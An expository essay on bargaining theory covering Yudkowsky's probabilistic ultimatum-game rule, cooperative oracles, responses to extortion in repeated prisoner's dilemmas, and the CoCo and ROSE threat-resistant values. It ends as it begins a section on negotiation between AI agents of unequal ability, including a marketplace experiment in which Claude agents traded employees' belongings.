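In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. The textbook advice is to accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this will offer almost nothing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), suggests that the responder instead always accept an offer it considers fair or better. It would accept a lower offer only with a probability low enough that the proposer gets slightly less, on average, than from a fair offer.

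Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100, the responder thinks an even split is fair, and the proposer offers 40. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 60p. A fair offer would have given the proposer 50, so p has to be just under 50/60, or 5/6, to make the low offer slightly worse for the proposer. The proposer then expects slightly less than 50 and the responder expects about 33.

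Yudkowsky's formula raises this fraction to the power of 1.01, so the proposer loses a little more as its offers get worse. For comparison, he cites an experiment that recorded how often people accept each offer.

| Offer out of 100 | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% | 48 |
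| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% | 47.4 |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% | 31.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% | 21.6 |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% | 18 |

People refuse very low offers much more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests this could make sense if some people are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 30 out of 100 with a probability of 70%, so the proposer gets 49 on average, slightly less than the 50 from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it with a probability of 90%, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering 30. The other responders would then have to refuse more often to protect themselves.

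The rule still wastes money when both sides are sincere. If the proposer believes a 60/40 split is fair, one deal in six fails and the two lose 17 out of 100 on average. Always refusing less than 50 would waste far more, because the deal would fail even if the partner offered 49.9 and thought that was fair.

Yudkowsky proposed a version without randomness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two agents can get 12 each by cooperating or 8 each by not cooperating. You think 12 each is fair, but your partner thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. If you accept those terms, you reward others for making similar claims. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for your partner, because your partner then does worse than under the division you think is fair. Your partner can accept for the same reason, and you both get more than 8.

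Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, here 11 for you and 12 for your partner. Both of you do better than with 10 and 11. But your partner could then say you deserve only 9 without losing anything itself, so a spiteful or careless partner has no reason to be fair. In Yudkowsky's version, your partner would lose a little by making such a claim.

### Commitment and the proposer's alternatives

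The responder must also consider what the proposer would get after a refusal. Suppose the proposer could earn 30 elsewhere. Equal gains would now give the proposer 65 and the responder 35, but the proposer offers only 25. If the responder accepts with a probability of 65/75, the proposer expects 69, which is more than the 65 it would get from a fair offer. To prevent this, the responder should compare the proposer's gains over its fallback, which are 35 from a fair deal and 45 from the low offer. It should accept the low offer with a probability just under 35/45, or 78%, which gives it an expected 19 or so.

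Yudkowsky makes the same point about a buyer of paperclips. If the buyer offers an unfairly low price, selling it only half the paperclips it wants is no penalty if it can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

Refusals deter a proposer only if the proposer expects them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who told his boss he would stay with 100% probability if he got the top performance rating, 90% if he got an average one and 70% if he got one below average. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll, so the scheme depended on trust, and a commenter warned that it would damage trust in most other workplaces. Yudkowsky's original setting removes the need for trust by assuming that the agents can read each other's source code.

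Another commenter objected that whoever commits first keeps the advantage. If a proposer has already committed to offering 20, the responder's policy can no longer change the offer. A responder could also abuse the rule by claiming that 90 is its fair share. Yudkowsky replies that the proposer can randomise too. If it offers 90 only half the time, the responder expects 45 and would do better by asking for 50. But he says nobody has derived the rule formally from more basic principles.

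People also dispute whether such a policy is itself a threat, since the responder would rather have 40 than nothing. The discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) tried to distinguish refusal from blackmail by asking what the wider culture considers legitimate, but didn't settle the question. The ROSE value, a bargaining solution intended to resist threats, uses a version of Yudkowsky's rule.

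### Outcomes that nobody considers exploitation

*Cooperative Oracles* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) extended the idea to any number of parties. Each party has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may be exploiting someone else. The group chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every party's fair set.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. Each gets 1 if both always cooperate and 0 if neither ever does.

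In his first example, each player feels exploited if the other gets more. The overlap contains only the outcomes where p equals q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

In the second, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit that a player falls short of 1.1, it also wants the other to fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. The first player therefore accepts an outcome only if

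2p − q ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p)).

The second player applies the same condition with p and q exchanged. In the best outcome that satisfies both conditions, each player cooperates 77% of the time and gets a payoff of about 0.77. If each had simply refused to let the other get more than 0.8, both would have got 0.8. The extra penalty therefore reduces each player's payoff by only 0.03, compared with 0.2 for the greedy claims behind it.

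In the third example, one player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it does so. The other insists only on not cooperating more than its partner. The outcomes both players consider fair range from one where each gets 1 to one where the first player gets −1 and the second gets 2. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and Garrabrant's procedure chooses between them arbitrarily, so a party that asks for too little may end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

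The parties' fair sets are certain to overlap if each set comes from a rule for responding to the others that meets three conditions. Whatever the others do, the party must have at least one acceptable action. Any random mixture of two acceptable actions must also be acceptable. If the others' actions approach a limit and the party's acceptable responses approach one too, the limiting response must be acceptable against the others' limiting actions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which every party's action is an acceptable response to the others' actions.

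Under this condition, a party can insist on "I won't cooperate more than you do", because it can always satisfy that by its own choice, but it can't require the other party to cooperate all the time, because no action of its own could make that true. Garrabrant also leaves open how a party should choose its fair set, much as Yudkowsky takes some definition of a fair division for granted.

### Repeated dealings with an extortionist

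A weaker party often deals with the same partner many times and can respond to how the partner has behaved. Researchers usually study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that let one player control the relationship between the two players' average payoffs. For example, an extortionist can ensure that its gain above 1 is always twice the other player's. A partner who always cooperates then gets 2.25 per round, while the extortionist gets 3.5. The partner can't do better if the extortionist never changes its strategy, so giving in looked like the best response.

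In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) asked what happens if the partner's strategy is fixed and the extortionist adapts. They call the partner's strategy **unbending** if the extortionist's average payoff falls whenever the extortionist raises its extortion factor. An extortionist who wants the highest payoff will then lower the factor towards 1, where both players get the same payoff.

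One unbending strategy is the PSO Gambler, found by an optimisation algorithm. After a round in which both players cooperated, it cooperates again. After a round in which only it cooperated, it cooperates about half the time, and after mutual defection about 12% of the time. If only it defected, it defects again. Against an extortionist with an extortion factor of 2, the Gambler gets 1.5 and the extortionist gets 2.

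The Gambler still gets less than the extortionist, and 0.75 less than it would have got by giving in. But the extortionist gets 1.5 less than it would from a compliant partner, and it could get 3 by playing fair. If the extortionist switches to fair play, the Gambler also gets 3, 0.75 more than it would have got by giving in. To break even, a weaker party therefore needs about as many rounds of fair play as it spent resisting. If the extortionist never changes, the weaker party only loses by resisting.

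A greedier extortionist also earns less against a generous version of Press and Dyson's strategy. If the generous player keeps its own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at twice the extortionist's, the extortionist gets 2.33 with an extortion factor of 2 but only 2.14 with a factor of 4.

Weaker parties do better if they can also deal with one another. Two Gamblers get 3 each when they meet, while two extortionists get 1 each. Chen and Fu calculate that natural selection can favour Gamblers over extortionists whose extortion factor is 2 in any population of at least three. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that, in populations where position matters, the long-run number of Gamblers stays almost constant even as extortionists become greedier.

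People do resist extortion in the laboratory. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionists earned more than every person they played, but less than the generous co-players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing cost the participants money and cost the extortionists more.

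The results are less encouraging when power is unequal. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion readily emerges once players differ in strategic power. Chen and Fu acknowledge that people may give up resisting in such cases, or when extortionists receive a bonus for winning. A player also has to recognise extortion before it can respond. *SODE* (2026) proposes testing this in agents built on language models by comparing how often an agent cooperates with generous and extortionate partners. An agent that treats both alike either cooperates with everyone, which makes it easy to exploit, or defects against everyone.

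### When refusal has little force

Refusal is harder for a party that depends on a single deal. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a small institute offered 40 out of 100 has a one in six chance of getting nothing. The gamble pays 33 on average, but if the institute's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 28. The other side may also doubt that the institute would really turn down 40 when it needs money for rent.

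The rule is much less effective if the others can go ahead without the weaker party. In the example with three organisations, the full programme is worth 100, and A and B can produce 80 without C. Suppose C thinks its Shapley value of 10 is fair, and A and B offer it 5. They would keep 95 if C accepted and 80 if it refused, compared with 90 under a fair deal. C should accept with a probability just under two thirds, which leaves it with about 3.3 on average. If C thought 20 was fair, it would have to refuse every lower offer, because A and B would get 80 whether C refused or received its fair share.

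If two votes can bind all three organisations, C's refusal doesn't affect the outcome. Garrabrant's framework in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* gives a similar result, since a player with no actions has to count every outcome as fair. His example is a spectator who wants the other two players to do badly. He changes the procedure so that those two can settle their outcome without considering the spectator's preferences. That seems sensible when the spectator is spiteful, but it would also let them ignore a bystander whom the agreement harms.

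A party that others can easily replace has the same problem. In *What game theory can teach us about standing up to bullies* (Kelly, 2023), Fu applies his result to a corporation that threatens to replace its farmworkers, and says a strike can shift the balance towards the workers. A strike can work because the workers refuse together, while a worker who refuses alone may lose the job.

### When both sides insist on their own norm

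Even a party with a veto may face a partner just as determined to defend a different idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues call this **normative disagreement** and tested it with separately trained AI agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing in any round where they choose differently. Suppose Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2. Bach produces the larger total, but Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off, so a reasonable principle supports each choice.

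In another game, the players move around a grid collecting coins. They get the largest total by always taking certain coins together, but one player benefits more from this than the other. An agent that also cares about equality would sometimes let the other player take a coin alone, without retaliating.

Some agents used a form of tit for tat. Each learned how both players should behave to maximise a chosen measure of welfare, and punished a partner who departed from that behaviour. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and a simpler coin game, separately trained agents usually managed to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when both partners used the same measure of welfare, and much worse when the partners used different ones. In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

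Stastny and colleagues then gave the agents **norm-adaptive policies**, which can follow more than one norm. Each agent had a set of acceptable welfare measures. If its partner seemed to be following a different measure, the agent chose again at random from its own set, and it punished only behaviour it identified as real defection. Cooperation improved significantly even when only one agent was flexible. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

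A flexible agent is easy to exploit. If one agent accepts either the largest total or the more equal outcome, and its partner accepts only the more equal one, the partner always gets its choice. An agent that accepts fewer norms gets better terms from flexible partners but fails to reach a deal more often with stubborn ones. Yudkowsky's rule is meant to limit this exploitation by leaving a partner slightly worse off for being stubborn, though some deals fail as a result.

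A party with a good fallback risks less by being stubborn, so this trade-off probably favours stronger parties. The experiments don't test that directly, because both players in the two bargaining games got nothing if they failed to cooperate. Each agent also knew the other's rewards, and the researchers had chosen the possible norms in advance.

Later papers study how to limit the damage when neither side will adapt. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton), agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other have strategies that guarantee each of them an outcome at least as good as its least preferred deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) proves this result and also proves that this kind of renegotiation can't guarantee anything better. If the possible deals range from an even split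 to 90 for the strong party and 10 for the weak one, the weak party can avoid a breakdown but can be sure of only 10.

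## What do threats do to the weaker party's share?

When a party refuses an offer, both sides get their fallbacks. A threat is a declared readiness to harm someone by an act one wouldn't choose for its own sake, and it makes the other side's fallback worse. If A can damage C's reputation with C's funders, C has to compare A's offer with something worse than working alone. Theorists' well-established method for valuing such threats gives more to whoever can do more harm. Attempts to find a rule that ignores threats have partly succeeded, but the resulting rules can treat weaker parties badly in other ways.

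### Half the total, plus or minus half of a contest

In Nash's 1953 model, each party chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the parties then divide the surplus over that outcome. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, gave a simple formula for two parties who can pay each other. They called the result the **CoCo value**, short for cooperative-competitive, and showed that several earlier theories of bargaining with threats agree with it in this case.

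The formula has a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, the parties do whatever produces the largest total and split it equally. In the competitive part, they imagine a contest in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Player 1 gets

½ × (largest total) + ½ × (value of the contest to player 1),

and player 2 gets the rest. The value of the contest is the largest lead that player 1 can guarantee itself while player 2 tries to keep that lead as small as possible. Nobody plays the contest. It only determines who pays whom.

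*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the beach, with 200 customers, and the airport, with 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| $3 vendor goes to | $1 vendor goes to | $3 vendor earns | $1 vendor earns | Total | $3 vendor's lead |
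|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120 | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Airport | Beach | 240 | 200 | 440 | 40 |
| Beach | Airport | 600 | 80 | 680 | 520 |
| Beach | Beach | 300 | 100 | 400 | 200 |

In the contest, the $3 vendor goes to the beach, and the $1 vendor follows to keep the lead down to 200. Half of the largest total is 340 and half the lead is 100, so the $3 vendor gets 440 and the $1 vendor gets 240. To reach this split, the $3 vendor takes the beach alone and pays the $1 vendor 160 to go to the airport. Neither vendor is making a threat, because both would choose the beach anyway if they couldn't agree. The CoCo value gives each of them an equal gain over that fallback.

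### What a power to harm is worth

The contest matters more when one party can hurt the other. If a party can do this without lowering its own payoff, the CoCo value gives it an extra amount equal to half of the harm. Suppose a player can choose between giving both players 2, and keeping 2 for itself while the other gets nothing. The harmful choice would put it 2 ahead, so the CoCo value raises its payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the other player's from 2 to 1.

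Threats can leave a weak party worse off than if it had never met the other side. In the example with three organisations, A and C can produce 50 as a pair, and their fallbacks are 40 and 0. Without threats, A gets 45 and C gets 5. If A can do 20 of damage to C without losing anything itself, the gap between their fallbacks grows from 40 to 60. A then gets 55 and C gets −5, which means C gives A 5 to avoid the damage.

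But a small party may also be able to do a lot of damage. If C could do 30 of damage to A as well, A's lead would shrink to 30 and C would get 10, twice what it gets when neither side can threaten the other. The CoCo value favours whichever party can do more harm while losing less itself, and that isn't always the larger one.

Kalai and Kalai's solution doesn't reward threats that would hurt the threatener more than the victim. If a player has to give up more than 2 to deprive the other of 2, the harmful choice no longer puts it ahead, and both get 2. Kalai and Kalai contrast this with a popular alternative that starts from what each player can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. That alternative still gives the threatener 3 here, because it ignores what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat.

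People sometimes carry out costly threats. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports experimental evidence that communicated threats increase the rate of costly punishment and deter others from exploiting their position. So a weak party may gain from a threat that the CoCo value treats as empty.

The CoCo value also gives a party a larger share if it can walk away. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for 40 and a distributor can sell it for 100. Each gains 30, so the distributor pays 70. If another buyer would pay the manufacturer 60, the manufacturer's gain rises to 40 and the distributor's falls to 20. Under the outside option principle, the rival offer would make no difference because it is below 70.

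All of this assumes that the parties can make binding agreements and pay each other freely, and that they don't mind risk. Kalai and Kalai add that countries may struggle to find an arbitrator who can enforce such an agreement.

### Spending on weapons nobody uses

If the power to harm is valuable in negotiations, parties will invest in it. Someone who gains a way to do $1,000 of damage at no cost to themselves can expect another $500 from the bargain, so they would pay almost $500 for it, even though this spending adds nothing to what the parties can share. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes this as an incentive for everybody to invent nastier ways of hurting everybody else, purely to influence the negotiations.

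*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies how much the division rule affects this waste. In its model, two sides claim the same land, and each divides its resources between guns and productive labour. Guns improve a side's chance of winning a conflict, but the two sides can avoid conflict by dividing the land. They know in advance which rule they will use.

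The first rule, equal gains, gives both sides the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. Equal sacrifice has both sides give up the same amount from the best deal each could get without making the other prefer to fight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls between these two. When the sides are identical, they buy the most guns under equal gains and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under all three rules, so both are best off under equal sacrifice.

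Under equal gains, both sides bear the loss when one buys guns, because the guns shrink the surplus they share, but only the buyer benefits from its stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, by contrast, the threat of conflict matters only because it limits how much the other side could ask for. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects, even when everyone who endorses them keeps some weapons.

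This result helps a smaller participant less than it seems to, because the proof covers only identical sides. In simulations with very different sides, there was sometimes no rule that both would prefer. The result also depends on each side valuing additional land less as it gets more. If the sides were dividing money and valued every unit equally, each side's best deal would be the total minus what the other expected from fighting. Equal sacrifices would then produce the same division as equal gains, and the norm would no longer discourage either side from buying guns.

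### Taking malice out of the fallback

Diffractor, a writer on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, looked for a rule that would work even when the parties can pay each other. In one example, Bob chooses what happens, and Alice can only pay him.

| Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 10 | 41 | 51 | 31 |
| The best total | 60 | 30 | 90 | −30 |
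| Harm | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

Without the harmful option, the CoCo value gives Bob 45 plus half of 31, which is 60.5, and leaves Alice with 29.5. With the harmful option, Bob gets 45 plus half of 100, which is 95, and Alice gets −5. Bob would never choose that option for its own sake, but having it available raises his share by 34.5.

An obvious remedy is to assume that Bob will do what is best for himself if the talks fail. The fallback is then 10 for Alice and 41 for Bob. They split the surplus of 39 equally, so Bob gets 60.5 whether or not he can harm Alice.

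When several parties act, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* therefore suggests using a **correlated equilibrium** as the fallback. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a random signal such as a traffic light, in which no party can do better by departing from its own part, so each would want to carry out its part if the talks broke down.

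There are usually many such plans. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight while the other swerves, or for them to toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each driver's fallback could be anything from −1 to 1, so they would still have to bargain over the fallback. With three or more parties, we also need to decide whether those outside a coalition would work together or separately.

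A small change in tastes can also have a large effect. Suppose the harmful option gives Bob 40.9 instead of 0. His favourite is worth 41 to him, so he still gets 60.5. If he comes to like harming Alice slightly more, and values the harmful option at 41.1, that option becomes his fallback. He then gets about 115.6, and Alice has to pay him so much that she ends up with −25.6. Bob would therefore have a strong reason to try to enjoy harming Alice more.

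One commenter on the proposal defended the CoCo approach, arguing that an agent that can choose its policy in advance might sensibly commit to harming the other side if talks fail, because this gets it a better deal. Another suggested that the fallback should be whatever would actually happen if negotiations broke down. That would be the most realistic fallback, but nobody will find out what it is if the parties always reach agreement.

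### The ROSE value

Diffractor proposed the **ROSE value** (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) on the Alignment Forum in 2022. In the example with Alice and Bob, Alice knows Bob would get 41 from his favourite option. She offers to pay him 11, and perhaps an extra cent as an incentive, if he instead chooses the option with the highest combined total. Bob gets 41 and Alice gets 49.

| | Alice and Bob, without the harmful option | Alice and Bob, with it |
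|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 29.5 and 60.5 | −5 and 95 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 29.5 and 60.5 | 29.5 and 60.5 |
| ROSE value | 49 and 41 | 49 and 41 |

Diffractor shows that when only Bob can act, this is the only division that meets five conditions. The parties achieve the largest possible total. Neither gets less than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself. Adding an option that only duplicates what somebody could already do changes nothing. Bob never loses by having more options. Giving a party a button that destroys the other's utility without lowering its own has no effect on the terms.

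The proof starts by giving Bob a different set of options. He can choose the best total, which gives Alice 60 and himself 30, or press a new button that gives Alice 49 and himself 41. Bob can guarantee himself 41, and Alice can't get less than 49. The largest total is 90, so they must get exactly those amounts. Now we also let Bob destroy as much of either party's utility as he likes, which by the last condition doesn't change what they get.

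Bob can already reproduce his original favourite by pressing the new button and destroying 39 of Alice's utility. He can reproduce the harmful option by destroying more, so adding both options doesn't change the division. Finally, we take away the new button and the power to destroy. Bob can't gain from losing options, and he can still guarantee himself 41 by choosing his favourite, so he gets 41 and Alice gets the other 49.

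If both players can act, ROSE imagines that a coin decides who moves first. Suppose player 1 makes its choice and player 2 responds. Player 1 can pay player 2 to choose the response that is best for the total, but it has to match what player 2 could get by acting selfishly. The most that player 1 can keep is

For each strategy player 1 could choose, we subtract the most that player 2 can get for itself from the largest total that player 2's response can produce. E1 is the largest of these differences.

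E2 is the same with the players reversed. The players are allowed to randomise, and whoever responds can see the probabilities but not the result. ROSE gives player 1

½ × (largest total) + ½ × (E1 − E2).

This formula is similar to CoCo's, but it compares how much surplus each player could extract instead of how far ahead each could get. If player 1 can destroy 100 of player 2's utility whatever player 2 does, both terms inside the brackets fall by 100. E1 stays the same, so player 1 gains nothing from being able to do this.

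### Resisting threats is not the same as helping the weak

ROSE can give a weaker party a much smaller share than CoCo does when nobody is making threats. In the hot-dog vendor example, if the $3 vendor moves first and takes the beach, the $1 vendor could earn 100 by following it there. The $1 vendor would earn 80 at the airport, so a payment of 20 is enough to send it there, and the $3 vendor keeps 580.

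If the $1 vendor moves first and takes the beach, it can pay the $3 vendor 60 to stay at the airport and keep 140 for itself. The two vendors can earn more in total by swapping places, but the $3 vendor only has to guarantee the $1 vendor the same 140, so it keeps 540. On average, the $3 vendor gets 560 and the $1 vendor gets 120, which is half of what the $1 vendor gets under CoCo, even though it faced no threat that the rule could have removed.

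The other drawback of ROSE is that a player may gain by losing options. Kalai and Kalai show that, for two players with no private information, only the CoCo value meets five conditions. The first two are that the parties achieve the largest total and that adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. The third is that an option that only duplicates a mixture of others makes no difference. The fourth is that a player who gets more than the other in every outcome gets at least as much from the agreement. The fifth is that having more actions never lowers a player's value.

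*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* argues that the last condition must be dropped. The proof starts with a player that can only carry out its most damaging strategy. Others might reasonably give such a player a lot, as they would give way to a car with no steering wheel. The condition then implies that the player must get at least as much if it has other options. But others have less reason to give way to a driver who can steer and chooses to drive straight at them.

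Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. If neither or both water it, they gain nothing. Under CoCo, one waters and the other pays 2, so each gets 3, even if one neighbour's sprinkler is broken. ROSE also gives them 3 each when both sprinklers work, but if one is broken, its owner gets 5 and the other neighbour gets 1, so both would like to break their own sprinkler first.

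They also admit that CoCo can seem unfair if only one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just enjoys looking at it, because it is odd for the owner to demand payment for watering it. CoCo discourages people from disabling themselves but encourages them to acquire ways of causing harm, and ROSE does roughly the opposite. Which is worse depends on whether it is easier to give up a useful ability or to develop a harmful one.

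### The bomb that nobody paid enough

Diffractor first extended ROSE to larger groups by treating each coalition and its opponents as two players, then calculating Shapley values. This gave some players less than they could guarantee themselves.

The example is a house with a bomb in it, and the calculation treats the bomb as a player with its own preferences. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so somebody has to put a dollar in to stop it from exploding. Two housemates each value the house at 10 and get nothing if it blows up, so the largest total is 19. The first version of ROSE gives the bomb −⅓ and each housemate 9⅔. The bomb explodes, because that guarantees it 0. With nine housemates, its share would be even lower, at −0.8.

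The calculation goes wrong because no team wants the bomb. Whichever side has the bomb must pay to keep it from going off, so a team loses a dollar when the bomb joins it. The only exceptions are when the bomb joins first or last, because then one of the two sides has no housemates. A small country could be in the same position if its cooperation benefits everybody else at a small loss to itself.

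The repaired version drops the idea of two opposing teams. It puts the players in a random order and lets each extract surplus from those after it, while allowing for what each of them could extract in turn. Let V(a to b) be what players a to b can obtain together, given what everybody before b has already done. For the last player, n,

V(a to n) = max over n's strategies of the total payoff of players a to n.

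For earlier players,

V(a to b) = max over b's strategies of [V(a to b + 1) − V(b + 1 alone)].

The subtracted term is what the group must give the next player to join. Player b gets the most that players 1 to b can obtain minus the most that players 1 to b − 1 can obtain. Its ROSE value is the average of this amount over all orders of the players.

Under the repaired version, the bomb gets 0 in every order and the housemates average 9.5 each. If a housemate comes first, the bomb second and the other housemate third, the first housemate pays the dollar. In other orders, the second housemate to appear may pay it. Diffractor shows that nobody gets less than their maximin payoff under this version.

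But ROSE also caps each player's payoff at the highest they could get in the original game, before any payments. The bomb's highest payoff is 0, so it only gets its dollar back, even though both housemates would lose everything without its cooperation. If the three had bargained under a unanimity rule with equal gains, each would have gained 6.3. ROSE therefore protects small participants from losing by taking part, but it may not reward them for being indispensable.

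### Threats with conditions attached

ROSE ignores the power to destroy only if the damage doesn't depend on what the victim does, but threats are usually conditional, as in "I'll hurt you unless you give me what I want."

Suppose Alice can set a trap on Bob's favourite option, so that he would get 0 from it instead of 41. If she moves first and sets the trap, the most Bob can get by acting selfishly is 30, from the option with the best total. Alice can then keep 60 of the 90 instead of 49. If Bob moves first, he can still keep 41. On average, Alice gets 54.5 and Bob gets 35.5, so the trap moves 5.5 from Bob to Alice.

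Making the trap more painful wouldn't help her, because Bob would already avoid it. In general, Diffractor finds that the gain from a conditional threat depends on what the threatener gets out of it, not how much it hurts the victim. If both sides became very good at making such threats, whichever moved first would get everything it wanted, so the result would be like a coin toss.

One reader questioned whether a rule should resist all threats of this kind. If you plan to steal my gold and I prepare to defend it, I make one of your options worse to get you to do what I want. In the formula, my defence looks the same as Alice's trap. A rule that ignored such defences would help thieves, and a weak party often depends on being able to make an attack less worthwhile. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know who was entitled to what before the bargaining started, which we can't tell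 from the payoffs alone.

### The baker who can't make a profit

Another reader raised a different problem. Bob has baked some bread, which he can either give to Alice or throw away, so he gets nothing from it if they don't make a deal. By the same reasoning as before, Alice only has to offer him one cent, and she gets almost all the benefit.

The reader answered that Bob should call Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he would rather not bake than accept less, so she has to commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 when she does. Bob still makes an average profit of only one cent, however much she values the bread.

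An institute that trains testers for a single developer may not get its money back if it waits until after the training to discuss terms. By negotiating first, it can at least avoid a loss. A party with several buyers would be safer, because it could sell to someone else.

The result depends on Bob being the only one who can act. Suppose the bread is worth $3 to Alice, and they can trade only if they both name the same price. Bob would name $3 if he moved first, and Alice would name almost nothing if she did. The ROSE value averages these two outcomes and gives them $1.50 each. A weak seller therefore does much better if it can commit to a price, which again raises the question of who gets to make proposals.

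When both sides must agree and can't pay each other, ROSE can also protect a party with a poor fallback. Suppose a developer and an institute must choose between two technical standards, or a lottery over them. One standard gives the developer 100 and the institute 20, and the other gives the developer 20 and the institute 100. The developer's fallback is 0. If the institute's fallback is 15, the Nash solution gives the institute 67.5, but if its fallback drops to −50, it gets 35. ROSE gives each of them 60 in both cases.

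The institute's fallback doesn't matter here because even the standard it likes least gives it 20. In ROSE, a party's fallback limits how much the other side can ask for, so it has no effect if the other side's favourite agreement already gives the party more than its fallback. Both parties also do at least as well as if a coin toss had decided who chose the agreement, with the loser still free to walk away. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so the parties may still disagree about which one to use. Diffractor suggests bargaining over these in further rounds, which should quickly narrow the gap, but hasn't proved that it would.

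### How much of this is proved

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013) sets out the theory of the CoCo value and proves that it is the only value that meets the paper's conditions for two parties. It leaves larger groups open. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a simple formula for any number of players and proves that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. For two players, the formula gives the CoCo value. It also takes threats into account, so having more parties doesn't in itself solve the problem of rewarding the power to harm.

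The case for ROSE is less complete. The uniqueness proof is convincing when only one party can act, if we accept its five conditions. Diffractor later adapted it to two active parties, but wasn't fully satisfied with the axioms this needed. The version for larger groups is proven to produce the largest total, give each party at least its maximin payoff, ignore unconditional destruction, and never change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. That work doesn't show that it is the only value with these properties, or derive it from more basic assumptions about how rational agents behave. There is also no proof that every game has a ROSE solution when the parties can't pay each other.

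After publishing ROSE, Diffractor reported finding a rule that might also stop conditional threats, but then found that it didn't. A later comment describes another candidate that provably stops them but still needs a lot of work. Diffractor's posts up to December 2024 don't include a finished version.

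## What happens when AI agents of unequal ability negotiate?

Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled, and the rules for valuing threats also depend on what the parties can do rather than on how well they argue. Equal skill is a doubtful assumption once people and firms let AI agents negotiate for them.

An agent's **ability** is how well it negotiates from a given position. Its **leverage** comes from the position itself, for example from a good fallback, patience or a veto. Researchers can measure the effect of ability by putting different agents in the same position, and the effect of leverage by putting the same agent in different positions. Neither result can be inferred from the other, because an agent might argue well and still overlook a good fallback.

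### A marketplace with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees of the AI company let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

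Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned which version would count only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

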